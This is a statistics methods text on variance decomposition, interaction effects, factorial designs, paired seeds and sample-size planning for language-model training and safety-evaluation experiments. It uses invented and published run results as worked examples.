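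The benchmark's large share of the variance is just as easy to misread. With direct use, models give a safe answer 33.8% of the time on the sycophancy benchmark and 83.5% of the time on TruthfulQA. The two tests differ in difficulty and define a safe answer differently. Switching to an easier test doesn't make a model safer, and the difference between the tests cancels when someone compares two models on the same test.

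### The same cells with different weights

Variance shares, like average effects, depend on how often each setting occurs. If the lab keeps the four cell means from its sixteen runs but gives mixture A a weight of 80%, the average effect moves from −5 to −14 points, and the intervention's share of the variance between cells rises from 9% to 55%.

If half the runs use the intervention in each mixture, and $w$ is the weight on A, the three parts of the variance are

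$$V_{\text{intervention}} = \frac{\tau(w)^2}{4} \qquad V_{\text{mixture}} = w(1-w)\,5^2 \qquad V_{\text{interaction}} = w(1-w)\,\frac{30^2}{4}$$

where 5 is the average difference between the mixtures and 30 is the difference between the simple effects. At 80% these come to 49, 4 and 36.

| Weight on A | Average effect | Intervention | Mixture | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +4 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
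| 33⅓% | 0 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | −5 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 80% | −14 | 55% | 4% | 40% |
| 100% | −20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The intervention's share of the variance can be anything from 0% to 100%, even if its effect on every model stays the same. The shares are identical in the rows for 20% and 50%, although the intervention is harmful on average in one and helpful in the other. Squaring removes the sign of the effect, so a lab can't tell from the share whether to use the intervention.

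A factor's share of the variance also depends on how the researcher varies that factor. If a lab uses the intervention in nine runs out of ten, a constant effect of $d$ contributes a variance of $0.09d^2$, compared with $0.25d^2$ if it uses the intervention in half of them. If the lab trains every model on the same data mixture, the mixture's share is zero, however much a different mixture would have changed the results.

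### Partial shares

Many papers report partial eta-squared, which leaves the other factors out of the denominator. Write $SS$ for a sum of squares. Ordinary eta-squared, the kind of share used so far, and partial eta-squared are

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{total}}} \qquad\qquad \eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{residual}}}$$

In the sixteen runs, the sum of squares is 100 for the intervention, 128 within cells and 1,228 in total. The intervention's ordinary share is 100/1,228 = 8%, but its partial share is 100/(100 + 128) = 44%. The partial shares of the intervention, the mixture and the interaction add up to 175%. A reader who took 44% as a portion of the total would think the intervention's share was about five times its actual size.

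Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, used partial shares to check a safety-scoring tool. One model, the auditor, questions the model under test, called the target, and another model, the judge, grades the conversation. The researchers varied all three. The targets came in three sizes, each in an ordinary "safe" version and an "abliterated" one that had lost its tendency to refuse. The partial shares varied a great deal with the models included:

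| Models included | Target | Auditor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and abliterated targets | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Abliterated targets only | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Safe targets only | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Both kinds, plus a frontier auditor and judge | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The judge's share runs from 0.18 to 0.69, so no single figure describes how much the judge matters, even within one study. Most of the change comes from the denominator. A partial share of 0.25 means the judge's sum of squares is about a third of the residual, while 0.69 means it is more than twice the residual. Converting the first three rows to ordinary shares gives about 12%, 12% and 18% for the judge. These figures are rough because they assume that the sums of squares add up to the total, which is only approximately true here. Still, they suggest that the rise from 0.25 to 0.40 reflects a smaller residual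 rather than real growth in the judge's part of the total.

The statistical model has no interaction terms, so if judges disagree more about some targets than others, the residual includes that disagreement. Removing half the targets can remove much of that disagreement. Gautam and colleagues therefore interpret only the ranking within each row, where the target always comes first.

A strict judge lowers every target's score, and this shift cancels when the same judge scores both targets being compared. A large judge share of the variance is therefore compatible with reliable comparisons between models. The auditor's effect probably cancels less, since a stronger auditor lowers the scores of safe targets and leaves smaller differences between them. Decomposing the scores can't show whether a shift cancels or changes the differences between targets, but decomposing those differences could.

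### When the cells have unequal numbers of runs

In a balanced design, each factor has one sum of squares. If the intervention is more common in one mixture than in the other, part of the variation could be attributed to either the intervention or the mixture, and methods differ in how they divide it.

Suppose the lab collects sixteen old runs instead of planning new ones. It finds one run without the intervention and seven with it in mixture A, and six without and two with it in mixture B. The cell means are the same as before. The sum of squares between cells is 900, and three standard methods give the intervention these parts of it:

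| Method | Average effect behind it | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, intervention entered first | −7.0 | 192 | 21% |
| Type II | −1.1 | 2.6 | 0.3% |
| Type III | −5.0 | 55 | 6% |

When the intervention is entered first, a Type I analysis compares all runs with the intervention to all runs without it. Most of the treated runs used mixture A, so this comparison attributes some of the difference between the mixtures to the intervention. Entering the mixture first would give the Type II result for the intervention.

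Type II compares treated and untreated runs within each mixture, then weights each mixture by $n_0 n_1/(n_0+n_1)$, where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of untreated and treated runs. This gives more weight to mixtures with a reasonable number of runs in both arms. The weight is 0.875 for A and 1.5 for B, so the large benefit in A and the smaller harm in B nearly cancel. Type III weights the mixtures equally and recovers the main effect of −5.

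All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and the word "share" doesn't specify which one the analyst measured. The Type II and Type III shares differ only because the intervention and the mixture interact.

Gringras used Type II sums of squares because one model, Gemini 3 Pro, had no usable results on sycophancy, and an equal-weight average over all cells needs a result in each of them. The shares add up to 98.6% because Type II leaves out variation it can't assign to a single factor. Gautam and colleagues also used Type II. They required judges and auditors to be at least as large as the target, so the smallest judge graded only the smallest targets.

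### Lewontin's argument from heritability

Geneticists had this dispute earlier, over heritability, which is the share of a trait's variance that an analysis assigns to genetic differences. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) argues against the idea that heritability shows how far medicine or a better environment could change a trait. Even if a trait has a heritability of 100% in today's population, a simple change in the environment could still alter it completely.

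His argument starts with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, their contributions can be measured by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one lays bricks and the other mixes the mortar, it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of brick and mortar. Genes and environment work together like the bricklayer and the mortar mixer, so it makes no sense to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

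Analysis of variance divides up differences from the average height instead of the height itself. This seems to avoid the problem, but Lewontin argued that it changes the question. The result depends on which genes and environments are common in the population. Genetic variance can be small because genes have little influence on the trait, or because everyone has the same ones. If two plant varieties do equally well on average but one does better in the cold, an analysis of plants from mostly cold places will show a genetic effect and very little interaction.

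Lewontin also concluded that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation, as it would if the invented lab adopted the intervention everywhere. The exception is the additive case, in which each factor has the same effect at every level of the other. He argued that finding little interaction in an analysis does not justify assuming additivity, because a population with a narrow range of environments may never show the interactions that occur outside that range.

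He recommended studying the norm of reaction, which records the outcome for each genotype in each environment. In his fruit fly example, temperature affected the survival of many genetic lines in different ways, and their survival curves crossed. The equivalent for the sixteen runs is the table of four cell means.

Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, defends a more modest use of variance shares. He agrees that one can't divide an individual's trait into genetic and environmental portions, but argues that a share can still provide evidence of causes in the population studied. A relationship can be causal even if it might not hold elsewhere. For example, we can say that sugar consumption causes diabetes without having studied the two under every possible condition. Experiments are needed to find out how far a result carries over. He adds that researchers have replicated few large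 interactions between genes and environments in humans.

This reply refutes the claim that a local analysis contains no causal information. The case is even stronger in a planned training experiment, because the researcher assigns the intervention. The intervention's 9% share comes from a real average effect in the sixteen runs. But Egeland assumes that interactions are not large, and in these runs the interaction accounts for 82% of the variance between cells.

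The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* describes a consensus among philosophers of biology, with a few dissenters, that heritability is a misleading guide to the genetic causes of human traits. Neven Sesardic, the most forceful dissenter, disagrees with Lewontin's followers partly about whether interactions are large enough to matter. One practical defence of heritability in the entry is that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits. This defence is weaker for labs, since they can often train the same starting checkpoint under several conditions.

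Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, accepts that moving from variance to causes is difficult but criticises Lewontin's examples for blurring the distinction between effects and measurable factors. That distinction also matters for training data, where a large variance share for "mixture" shows that results differ between mixtures, but not whether the cause is topic, format, answer length or something else.

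### Shares mislead even without an interaction

Additivity rescues less than Lewontin's exception might suggest. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, invented a table of plant heights with no interaction at all:

| Breed | Expensive fertiliser | Average fertiliser | Cheap fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified | 85 | 55 | 25 |
| Normal | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Old | 75 | 45 | 15 |

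The sums of squares are 5,400 for fertiliser and 150 for breed, so fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variance. For a farmer who now uses all the breeds and fertilisers equally, breed may still be the better investment, because the gain depends on how many plants the money can switch. Suppose the farmer can afford to raise the share of plants on expensive fertiliser only from a third to 40%, with 30% on each of the others. The average height then rises by 3 units. If the same money would switch every plant to the modified breed, the average would rise by 5.

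If the data mixture explains most of the variance but a lab can afford to change it only slightly, adding a safety stage might help more, even if that stage explains only a tiny share of the variance.

Northcott recommends reporting the outcome with the cause minus the outcome with a stated alternative, with all else equal. For a modified plant, expensive fertiliser adds 30 units compared with average fertiliser. This difference is a simple effect. He also thinks this approach allows a sensible answer for individual cases, which many critics and defenders of heritability consider impossible. We can say how much the fertiliser contributed to a particular plant's height if we also say which fertiliser the plant would otherwise have had.

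### Interactions assumed away

Some decompositions report no interaction because their design can't measure one. *GSLM2* compares the randomness from the two training stages of its speech models, the encoder and the language model. The researchers trained eight encoders with different seeds and a fixed language-model seed, then used one of those encoders to train language models with eight different seeds. These runs cover only 15 of the 64 possible seed combinations.

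The encoder's share of the total variance ranges from about 67% to 98%, depending on the test. These figures assume that the effects of the two seeds simply add up, with negligible interaction, as the paper states. Write $\sigma_E^2$ and $\sigma_L^2$ for the separate variances from the encoder and the language model, and $\sigma_{EL}^2$ for their interaction. Apart from noise between identical runs, the two experiments measure

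$$V_1 = \sigma_E^2 + \sigma_{EL}^2 \qquad\qquad V_2 = \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_{EL}^2$$

Each of the two variances includes the whole interaction, so their sum counts it twice. The experiments can't separate the interaction from the other terms, but it can't be larger than the smaller variance, so the sum is too large by at most that amount.

On a test of distinguishing real words from invented ones, the standard deviations are 0.99 points for the encoder and 0.16 for the language model. Even if all the variation between language-model seeds were interaction, the encoder alone would account for about 97% of the variance instead of 98%. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, the standard deviations are 0.88 and 0.62, and the encoder's share could be as low as 51% instead of 67%. Both calculations treat the estimates as exact, but eight runs are too few to justify that. Assuming no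 interaction therefore makes little difference on the first test but matters on the second, where these models do little better than guessing.

The shares also apply only to the training recipe in which they were measured. The standard deviation between encoders was 0.75 points on the average score in the final recipe and 1.63 in the original. The variance between encoders was therefore nearly five times as large in the original, so the encoder's share there can't be inferred from its share in the final recipe.

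### Too few levels

Even when $N$ runs differ only by noise, a factor with $k$ levels accounts for an average of $(k-1)/(N-1)$ of the variance. With sixteen runs, that is 7% for a factor with two levels and 47% for a factor with eight. A table that attributes almost half the variance to eight seeds may therefore contain no evidence that seeds matter.

Omega-squared, a measure related to eta-squared, subtracts the amount expected from noise. In Gringras's decomposition, the two match to one decimal place because the noise averages out over 60,112 answers. But more answers don't help a study with only a handful of models or benchmarks draw conclusions about models or benchmarks in general.

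Gringras also estimated what share of the differences between models' overall safety scores would persist with other scaffolds and benchmarks. The estimate, from five models, is 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and to 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model. Given these data, the overall score could be useless for ranking models or very good at it. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a release decision on such a score, but doesn't claim to have shown that it is unreliable.

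### Deciding what to repeat

Even rough estimates of variance can show which kind of repetition would help most. For the speech models, the average score has a standard deviation of 0.75 points between encoders and 0.27 between language models. Training eight language models on one encoder gives a standard error of about 0.76 points for the recipe's mean score, while training one language model on each of two encoders gives about 0.56. The interaction between encoder and language model doesn't change this conclusion, because averaging over it also requires new encoders.

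Gringras similarly projected that going from four scaffolds to eight and from four benchmarks to twelve would raise the estimated reliability from 0.25 to 0.51. Because the 0.25 estimate is so uncertain, the 0.51 is more useful as a sign that four benchmarks are too few than as a forecast.

When the question is about an intervention, the relevant variance is that of the effect. In the sixteen runs, the changes within each mixture have a variance of 26.7 squared points. The variance of the effect between mixtures is about 443, after subtracting the part due to differences between pairs. If the lab regards A and B as a sample of the mixtures it will use in future, it can predict the standard error of the average effect under different plans:

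| Mixtures | Pairs in each | Total pairs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 10.7 |

Doubling the number of pairs in A and B barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original eight pairs over four mixtures reduces it by more than a quarter. The figure of 443 comes from only two mixtures and could easily be wrong by a factor of five. Even if the true value were a fifth of that, it would be about three times the variance between pairs, and new mixtures would still be the better choice.

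If the lab will use only A and B, in equal amounts, the standard error is 1.8 points, and doubling the number of pairs would lower it to 1.3.

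## Designs and standard errors that take interactions into account

Besides deciding what to repeat, a lab has to choose which combinations of changes to test. If it never trains a model with two changes together, no later analysis can show how they interact.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers often test several changes by making each one alone and comparing the result with a shared baseline. They usually call this an ablation study, although strictly an ablation removes something from a finished recipe.

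Suppose the lab with the sixteen invented runs had started from mixture A without the intervention, where misbehaviour is 40%. Adding the intervention alone lowers it to 20%, and switching to mixture B alone lowers it to 30%. Making both changes leaves it at 40%, rather than the 10% it would be if the two effects added up.

Removing changes one at a time from the finished recipe gives the opposite impression, that both are harmful. Misbehaviour is 40% with the intervention and mixture B. It falls to 30% without the intervention, and to 20% with the intervention and mixture A. Each of these comparisons is a correct simple effect, but it applies only to the combination the lab started from.

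If the shared baseline run comes out three points worse than usual by chance, every change will look three points better than it is. Five improvements over one baseline run are therefore much weaker evidence than five improvements over five separate baseline runs.

In a full factorial design, the lab trains every combination. Each run then contributes to every comparison, because half of the runs have any given change and half don't. With five changes there are 32 combinations. If the standard deviation between repeated runs is $\sigma$, comparing the 16 runs that have a change with the 16 that don't gives a standard error of

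$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{16}+\tfrac{1}{16}} \approx 0.35\,\sigma$$

and the same 32 runs give this precision for all five changes. An ablation study would need 16 runs of the baseline and 16 of each change, or 96 in total, to match it. The ablation is still the better design for someone who will definitely keep the baseline and add only one change, since all of its runs are then at the right corner.

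### Training half of the combinations

The number of combinations doubles with each added change, so testing all combinations of ten changes would take 1,024 runs. A fractional factorial design runs only a carefully chosen subset, but some effects then become impossible to tell apart, which is called aliasing.

Here is a small invented case with three factors and four of the eight combinations:

| Intervention | Mixture | Optimiser | Misbehaviour |
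|---|---|---|---|
| With | B | New | 30% |
| With | A | Old | 30% |
| Without | B | Old | 40% |
| Without | A | New | 40% |

The design looks fair, because each mixture and each optimiser occurs once with the intervention and once without it. The intervention seems to lower misbehaviour by 10 points. But the same numbers would appear if the intervention did nothing, and the new optimiser worked well with mixture B and badly with mixture A. The runs with the intervention are exactly the runs in which mixture and optimiser suit each other. Write each factor as −1 or +1, with +1 for "with", B and "new". All four runs then satisfy

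$$x_{\text{intervention}} = x_{\text{mixture}} \times x_{\text{optimiser}}$$

so the comparison measures the intervention's effect plus the interaction of the other two factors. Training these four combinations with a hundred seeds each would give a very precise estimate of that sum. Only the missing combinations can split it.

Aliasing does less damage with more factors. Sengupta's experiment on five changes to a small language model used the 16 combinations whose five codes multiply to +1, which are the five with one change, the ten with three and the one with all five. Each main effect is then aliased with a four-way interaction, and each two-way interaction with a three-way one. Such high-order interactions are often small, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

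The five changes were mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks; the Muon optimiser; a hybrid that replaces six of the eight attention layers with a recurrent memory; extra normalisation; and the attention gate. The table gives each change's average effect on the loss in nats, where a negative number is an improvement.

| Change | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Mean |
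|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −0.0964 | −0.1001 | −0.0983 |
| Muon | −0.0486 | −0.0526 | −0.0506 |
| Hybrid | −0.0369 | −0.0361 | −0.0365 |
| Normalisation | −0.0190 | −0.0198 | −0.0194 |
| Gate | +0.0021 | +0.0015 | +0.0018 |

The large gains are mostly additive. The biggest two-way interaction is 0.0122, and even with the noise margin of 0.0043 added, it is below the 0.02 that Sengupta had set as practically important. Of the sixteen combinations, the one with all five changes had the lowest loss with both seeds.

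"Mostly" leaves room for differences that would matter to someone choosing between modest refinements. Six of the ten two-way interactions exceed the noise margin. If the three-way interactions are negligible, the published figures imply these simple effects:

| Change | Depends on | Effect without it | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Muon | −0.049 | −0.024 |
| Normalisation | Experts | −0.008 | −0.031 |
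| Gate | Muon | −0.010 | +0.013 |

Muon halves the benefit of the hybrid, and experts nearly quadruple the benefit of normalisation. The interaction between the gate and Muon, in the last row, would help explain why the gate is useful when added alone to the plain baseline but not on average. Sengupta does not draw that conclusion, because the design cannot separate this interaction from the three-way interaction of normalisation, experts and the hybrid.

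The plain baseline is not one of the sixteen combinations, so it allows a rough check. If all interactions among three or more changes were zero, its loss could be predicted from the sixteen. For seed 0, the predicted change in loss from adding the gate to the baseline is about +0.001, but the measured change was −0.019. The gap is about four times the standard error implied by Sengupta's noise estimate, so some higher-order interactions are probably real, although many small ones could add up to it. The split by Muon is a good reason to run the missing combinations, but these results don't yet establish it.

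The second seed also made it possible to measure noise. With one seed there are 16 results and 16 quantities to estimate, which leaves no data for measuring noise. Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero and treats their typical spread as noise. This gave a standard deviation between runs of about 0.020, and only experts, Muon and the hybrid stood out. The standard deviation from repeated runs was 0.0036, so Lenth's method had counted real effects as noise.

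Sengupta could instead have used the 32 runs to test all 32 combinations with one seed each. The main effects would have had the same standard error and no aliasing, but the runs would have given no direct measure of noise. The full set is probably the better use of the same compute for a lab that already knows its noise from earlier work and cares mainly about interactions.

### Pairing the two arms

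A lab can reduce noise without training more models if the two arms share some of their randomness. With $n$ runs in each arm, the variance of the difference between the arm means is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of treated and untreated runs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two members of a pair. If the arms are about equally noisy, pairing multiplies the variance by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.9 is then worth ten times as many runs.

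Correlations that high do occur. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared runs of a simulated economy with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. A learning program played the government. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and the government's objective. In one comparison, wealth inequality fell by an estimated 0.039, with a paired 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052. An analysis that ignored the pairing could not rule out a rise. Sharma suggests that the seed determines which broad tax regime the government learns, and that the basic income only adjusts policy within that regime.

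Language models are better paired by a shared base model than by a shared seed number. *The MultiBERTs* took 25 BERT models from different pretraining seeds and continued training each one on text with the gendered pronouns swapped at random, to weaken the models' association between occupations and gender. The bias score, which correlates each model's behaviour with real employment statistics, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 in the untreated models and from about 0.0 to 0.4 in the treated ones. Because those ranges overlap, a comparison of one untreated and one treated model chosen at random could easily have suggested that the treatment increased bias. Within pairs, bias fell in most cases, by 0.162 on average.

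To measure the uncertainty, *The MultiBERTs* introduced a procedure called the multi-bootstrap:

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the original 25, with replacement, and take both the treated and the untreated model for each seed drawn.
2. Draw 60 occupations from the 60 in the test in the same way, and use them for both arms.
3. Recompute the average difference between the arms.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty, and the share with the wrong sign serves as a p-value, here 0.001.

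Each base model had five classifiers trained on top of it. The procedure averages over those five in each draw rather than counting them as extra seeds. If the arms share no base models, it draws seeds for each arm separately.

Pairing runs by seed doesn't always reduce the standard error. In *Memory or a Clock?*, the two kinds of agent had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across 30 shared seeds. If the runs were unrelated, their differences would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. The published paired interval implies almost exactly that, so the correlation between paired runs must have been close to zero. Rerunning a seed reproduced the weights bit for bit, which rules out hardware noise as the reason. A shared seed probably does little to make two runs similar when the networks have different architectures and soon receive different observations.

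In the sixteen invented runs, the paired standard error of the average effect is 1.83 points, while an analysis that ignored the pairs would give 1.63. The paired figure is larger because treated and untreated scores have a correlation of −0.89 in mixture A, where the starting points with the most misbehaviour before the intervention had the least after it. The correlation in mixture B is zero. The lab should report 1.83 because the runs share starting points and, if the negative correlation is real, the smaller figure leaves out part of the error. *The MultiBERTs* treats negative correlations as unlikely, which seems reasonable for most interventions, but an intervention that works best on the models that misbehave most could produce one.

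When the correlation is zero, pairing leaves the variance unchanged but can widen the confidence interval, so Sharma is not quite right that it has no downside in that case. Three pairs leave two degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, whereas two separate groups of three leave four, so pairing raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.8 to 4.3. With equally noisy arms, the correlation has to exceed about 0.58 before the paired interval is typically narrower, or about 0.14 with ten pairs.

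### What more prompts cannot fix

The effect itself can vary from run to run, and testing each model more thoroughly does nothing about that. Let $\sigma_v^2$ be the variance of the true effect between starting points, $\sigma_r^2$ the variance from training randomness that the two members of a pair don't share, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance that one test prompt contributes to the difference. With $n$ pairs and $m$ prompts per model,

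$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_r^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{n\,m}$$

The number of prompts, $m$, appears only in the last term, so increasing $m$ shrinks that term toward zero but leaves the other unchanged. Sampling more answers to each prompt also reduces only the last term.

If each rate in the sixteen runs comes from 1,000 independent answers, sampling error in the test accounts for about 4 of the 26.7 squared points of variance in the changes within a mixture.

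| Plan | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|
| 8 pairs, 1,000 prompts | 1.83 |
| 8 pairs, 10,000 prompts | 1.69 |
| 8 pairs, unlimited prompts | 1.67 |
| 16 pairs, 1,000 prompts | 1.29 |

The same limit applies to the agents in *Memory or a Clock?*, where detecting a five-point difference in final success would take 43 seeds with one evaluation of each model and 36 with three. Evaluation noise makes up a quarter of the variance, so even perfect evaluation would require about 32 seeds.

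Repeating the evaluation is worthwhile when evaluation is the main source of noise. The same study also scored each run yes or no on whether the agent had "acquired" the task, and 76% of the variance in that score came from evaluation. Evaluating each run three times cut the number of seeds needed to detect a ten-point difference from 93 to 46. A small pilot that tests each model twice can show a lab whether evaluation is its main source of noise.

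### Three intervals for the same average

The average effect in the sixteen runs is −5 points. Its 95% interval depends on what the lab wants the average to describe.

| Treatment of the mixtures | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.83 | 6 | 2.45 | −9.5 to −0.5 |
| Ignored: eight pairs as one simple sample | 5.92 | 7 | 2.36 | −19.0 to +9.0 |
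| Random | 15.0 | 1 | 12.7 | −196 to +186 |

If the mixtures are fixed, the claim concerns A and B in equal amounts and nothing else. The only uncertainty comes from having four pairs in each, so the standard error uses the spread of the changes within each mixture:

$$SE^2 = w_A^2\,\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + w_B^2\,\frac{s_B^2}{n_B} = \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{26.7}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{26.7}{4} \approx 3.33$$

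Its square root is 1.83. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent and that the changes are roughly normal and equally variable in both mixtures. The same formula works for other weights. For example, a lab that will use mixture A for 80% of its runs gets an average of −14 with an interval from −19.2 to −8.8.

The interval of −9.5 to −0.5 is for the mean change, and none of the eight individual changes falls inside it. It can give a false impression of a modest, reliable benefit, because a forecast for a single new run would need a much wider range.

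Entering the eight changes into a standard one-sample formula gives the interval from −19.0 to +9.0. Their standard deviation is 16.7, and dividing by $\sqrt{8}$ gives a standard error of 5.92. This would be defensible if the lab had chosen the mixture for each pair by coin toss, but it planned four pairs on each. The interval is too wide for a claim about A and B, because the formula wrongly counts the 30-point difference between them as noise. If the claim is about mixtures in general, the interval is too narrow, because the formula treats four pairs on one mixture as four separate pieces of evidence about new mixtures.

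If the mixtures are random, the data contain only two independent observations, −20 and +10. Their mean has a standard error of 15, and with one degree of freedom the multiplier is 12.7, which gives ±191 points. A rate can't change by more than 100 points, so the interval includes every possible effect. This calculation also assumes that effects are normally distributed across mixtures, and two values are too few to check that.

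Bootstrapping would only hide the problem. Resampling the two mixtures with replacement gives A twice, B twice or one of each, so the average can only come out near −20, +10 or −5. The resulting interval of roughly −20 to +10 looks informative only because the bootstrap cannot account for mixtures other than A and B.

Spreading the same eight pairs over more mixtures narrows the interval far more than it lowers the standard error, because the multiplier falls too. If the effect varies between mixtures as much as the two in hand suggest, the typical intervals would be:

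| Mixtures | Pairs in each | 95% interval around the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | ±191 |
| 4 | 2 | ±34 |
| 8 | 1 | ±18 |

With only one pair of runs per mixture, we can't tell whether an odd result comes from the mixture or from the run. This doesn't matter for estimating the average effect over mixtures in general.

Treating a factor as fixed or random can change a published conclusion. *The MultiBERTs* also reports results for 25 models trained from scratch on the text with swapped pronouns. Their bias score was 0.064 lower than that of the models that had only continued their training on it. Resampling only the seeds, with the 60 occupations fixed, gave a p-value of 0.005, while resampling only the occupations gave 0.053 and resampling both gave 0.132. The difference is therefore well supported for those 60 occupations but not for occupations in general.

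In *Memory or a Clock?*, test maps play the same role. Estimating the difference between the two agents to within five points takes 21 seeds if the 64 test maps are fixed, and 178 if the claim covers new maps. No number of seeds would give that precision for the score of the agent without memory on new maps, because the choice of 64 maps alone contributes too much error.

### Runs that share a base model

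Several runs from one base model resemble each other more than runs from different base models do. If $k$ base models have $n$ runs each, and results from the same base model correlate at $\rho$, the runs are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For five base models with five seeds each:

| Correlation within a base model | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|
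| 0 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 5 |

Africa and Mani found that consistency training had opposite effects on different kinds of misbehaviour. They used a sign test to check whether each method improved more or fewer than half of its runs. Most cells of their main comparison contain about 25 runs, from five models with five seeds each, and the test treats every run as independent. With the Self-Confidence method, sycophancy fell in only 4 of 27 runs (p = 0.0003).

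The results from one base model are clearly not independent, since sycophancy rose sharply in one version of Llama-3.1-8B and barely changed in the other. If the base model completely determined the direction of the change, each model would count as one coin toss. Five models that all changed in the same direction would give a p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.06$, and all seven in the study would give 0.016. Africa and Mani's threshold, after correcting for 28 tests, is 0.0018, so no result could have passed. Seven may also be too high a count, since some of the models are two versions of the same one.

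The published p-values test the hypothesis that the training is equally likely to help or harm in every run, whatever the base model. Under that hypothesis, the runs would behave like independent coin tosses, so the test is valid. Rejecting the hypothesis shows that the method shifts sycophancy in at least some of these models, but readers are likely to conclude that the method would do so in most other models, which the test doesn't show.

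Runs can also share a baseline. In a check on how the scoring threshold affected emergent misalignment, Africa and Mani compared 75 finished runs with 20 first-stage models and reported p-values below $10^{-17}$. Several finished runs must have been compared with the same first-stage model. If that model scored unusually badly when tested, all of those runs would seem to have improved. The improvement appeared in at least 96% of runs at every threshold, so it is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than the p-values imply.

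The simplest remedy is to average the results across seeds within each base model and analyse those averages. With five models, this leaves five numbers and a multiplier of 2.78. A mixed model with a random effect for the base model does much the same, provided it also lets the intervention's effect vary between base models. If it lets only the baseline level vary, the standard error will be too small. A lab interested only in these five models can treat them as fixed and use the spread between seeds, as the lab with two fixed mixtures did.

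### How many seeds a comparison needs

Given an estimate of the noise, a lab can work out how many runs it needs before it starts. For two unpaired arms, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference and $n$ is the number of seeds in each arm. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Their three Greek-language runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points in accuracy. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would therefore take about 11 seeds per arm, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the cost. They could afford neither.

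These counts depend on a standard deviation estimated from only three runs. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, and putting those limits into the formula gives from 3 to about 400 seeds for the 6.3-point effect. The normal distribution is also doubtful, since two of the runs scored about 76% and the other 69%. If a third of runs collapse like that, a pilot with three seeds would contain no collapses about 30% of the time, and the lab would then plan an experiment that is much too small.

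Kirouane and Petrocheilos did find one statistically significant accuracy effect in the Greek study, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training (permutation test, p = 0.0008). The difference is smaller than the 7.7-point range they saw between seeds, but it comes from 15 separately trained models rather than one run per arm. A factorial design gets its precision in the same way, by comparing groups of runs that also differ in other respects.

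With paired arms, the variance of the paired differences replaces $2\sigma^2$. *Memory or a Clock?* plans for an 80% chance of detection, which replaces the 1.28 with 0.84. With that value, the Greek study would need 8 seeds per arm instead of 11 to detect its largest effect.

### Why interactions usually need more runs

Subtracting one simple effect from another leaves more noise than averaging the two. Suppose that $N$ unpaired runs fill the four cells of a 2×2 table equally. Then

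$$SE_{\text{main}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad\qquad SE_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The interaction has twice the standard error, so detecting one as large as the main effect takes four times as many runs. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) adds the assumption that interactions are typically half the size of main effects, which multiplies the number by four again. Medical trials face the same arithmetic. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives the total number of patients needed when the main effect is 0.3 standard deviations:

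| Interaction (standard deviations) | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 664 |
| 0.3 | 2,656 |
| 0.15 | 10,624 |

An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only about an 11% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. If the estimated interaction is significant, it is either at least 2.8 times the true size or has the wrong sign. A significant interaction of this kind in a small study is therefore very likely exaggerated.

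Sengupta's single noise margin for all fifteen effects is consistent with this, as *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) explains. When the factors are coded as −1 and +1, every effect has the same standard error, but the interaction's coefficient is smaller. Sengupta halves the interaction, which also halves its standard error, so the number of runs needed stays the same.

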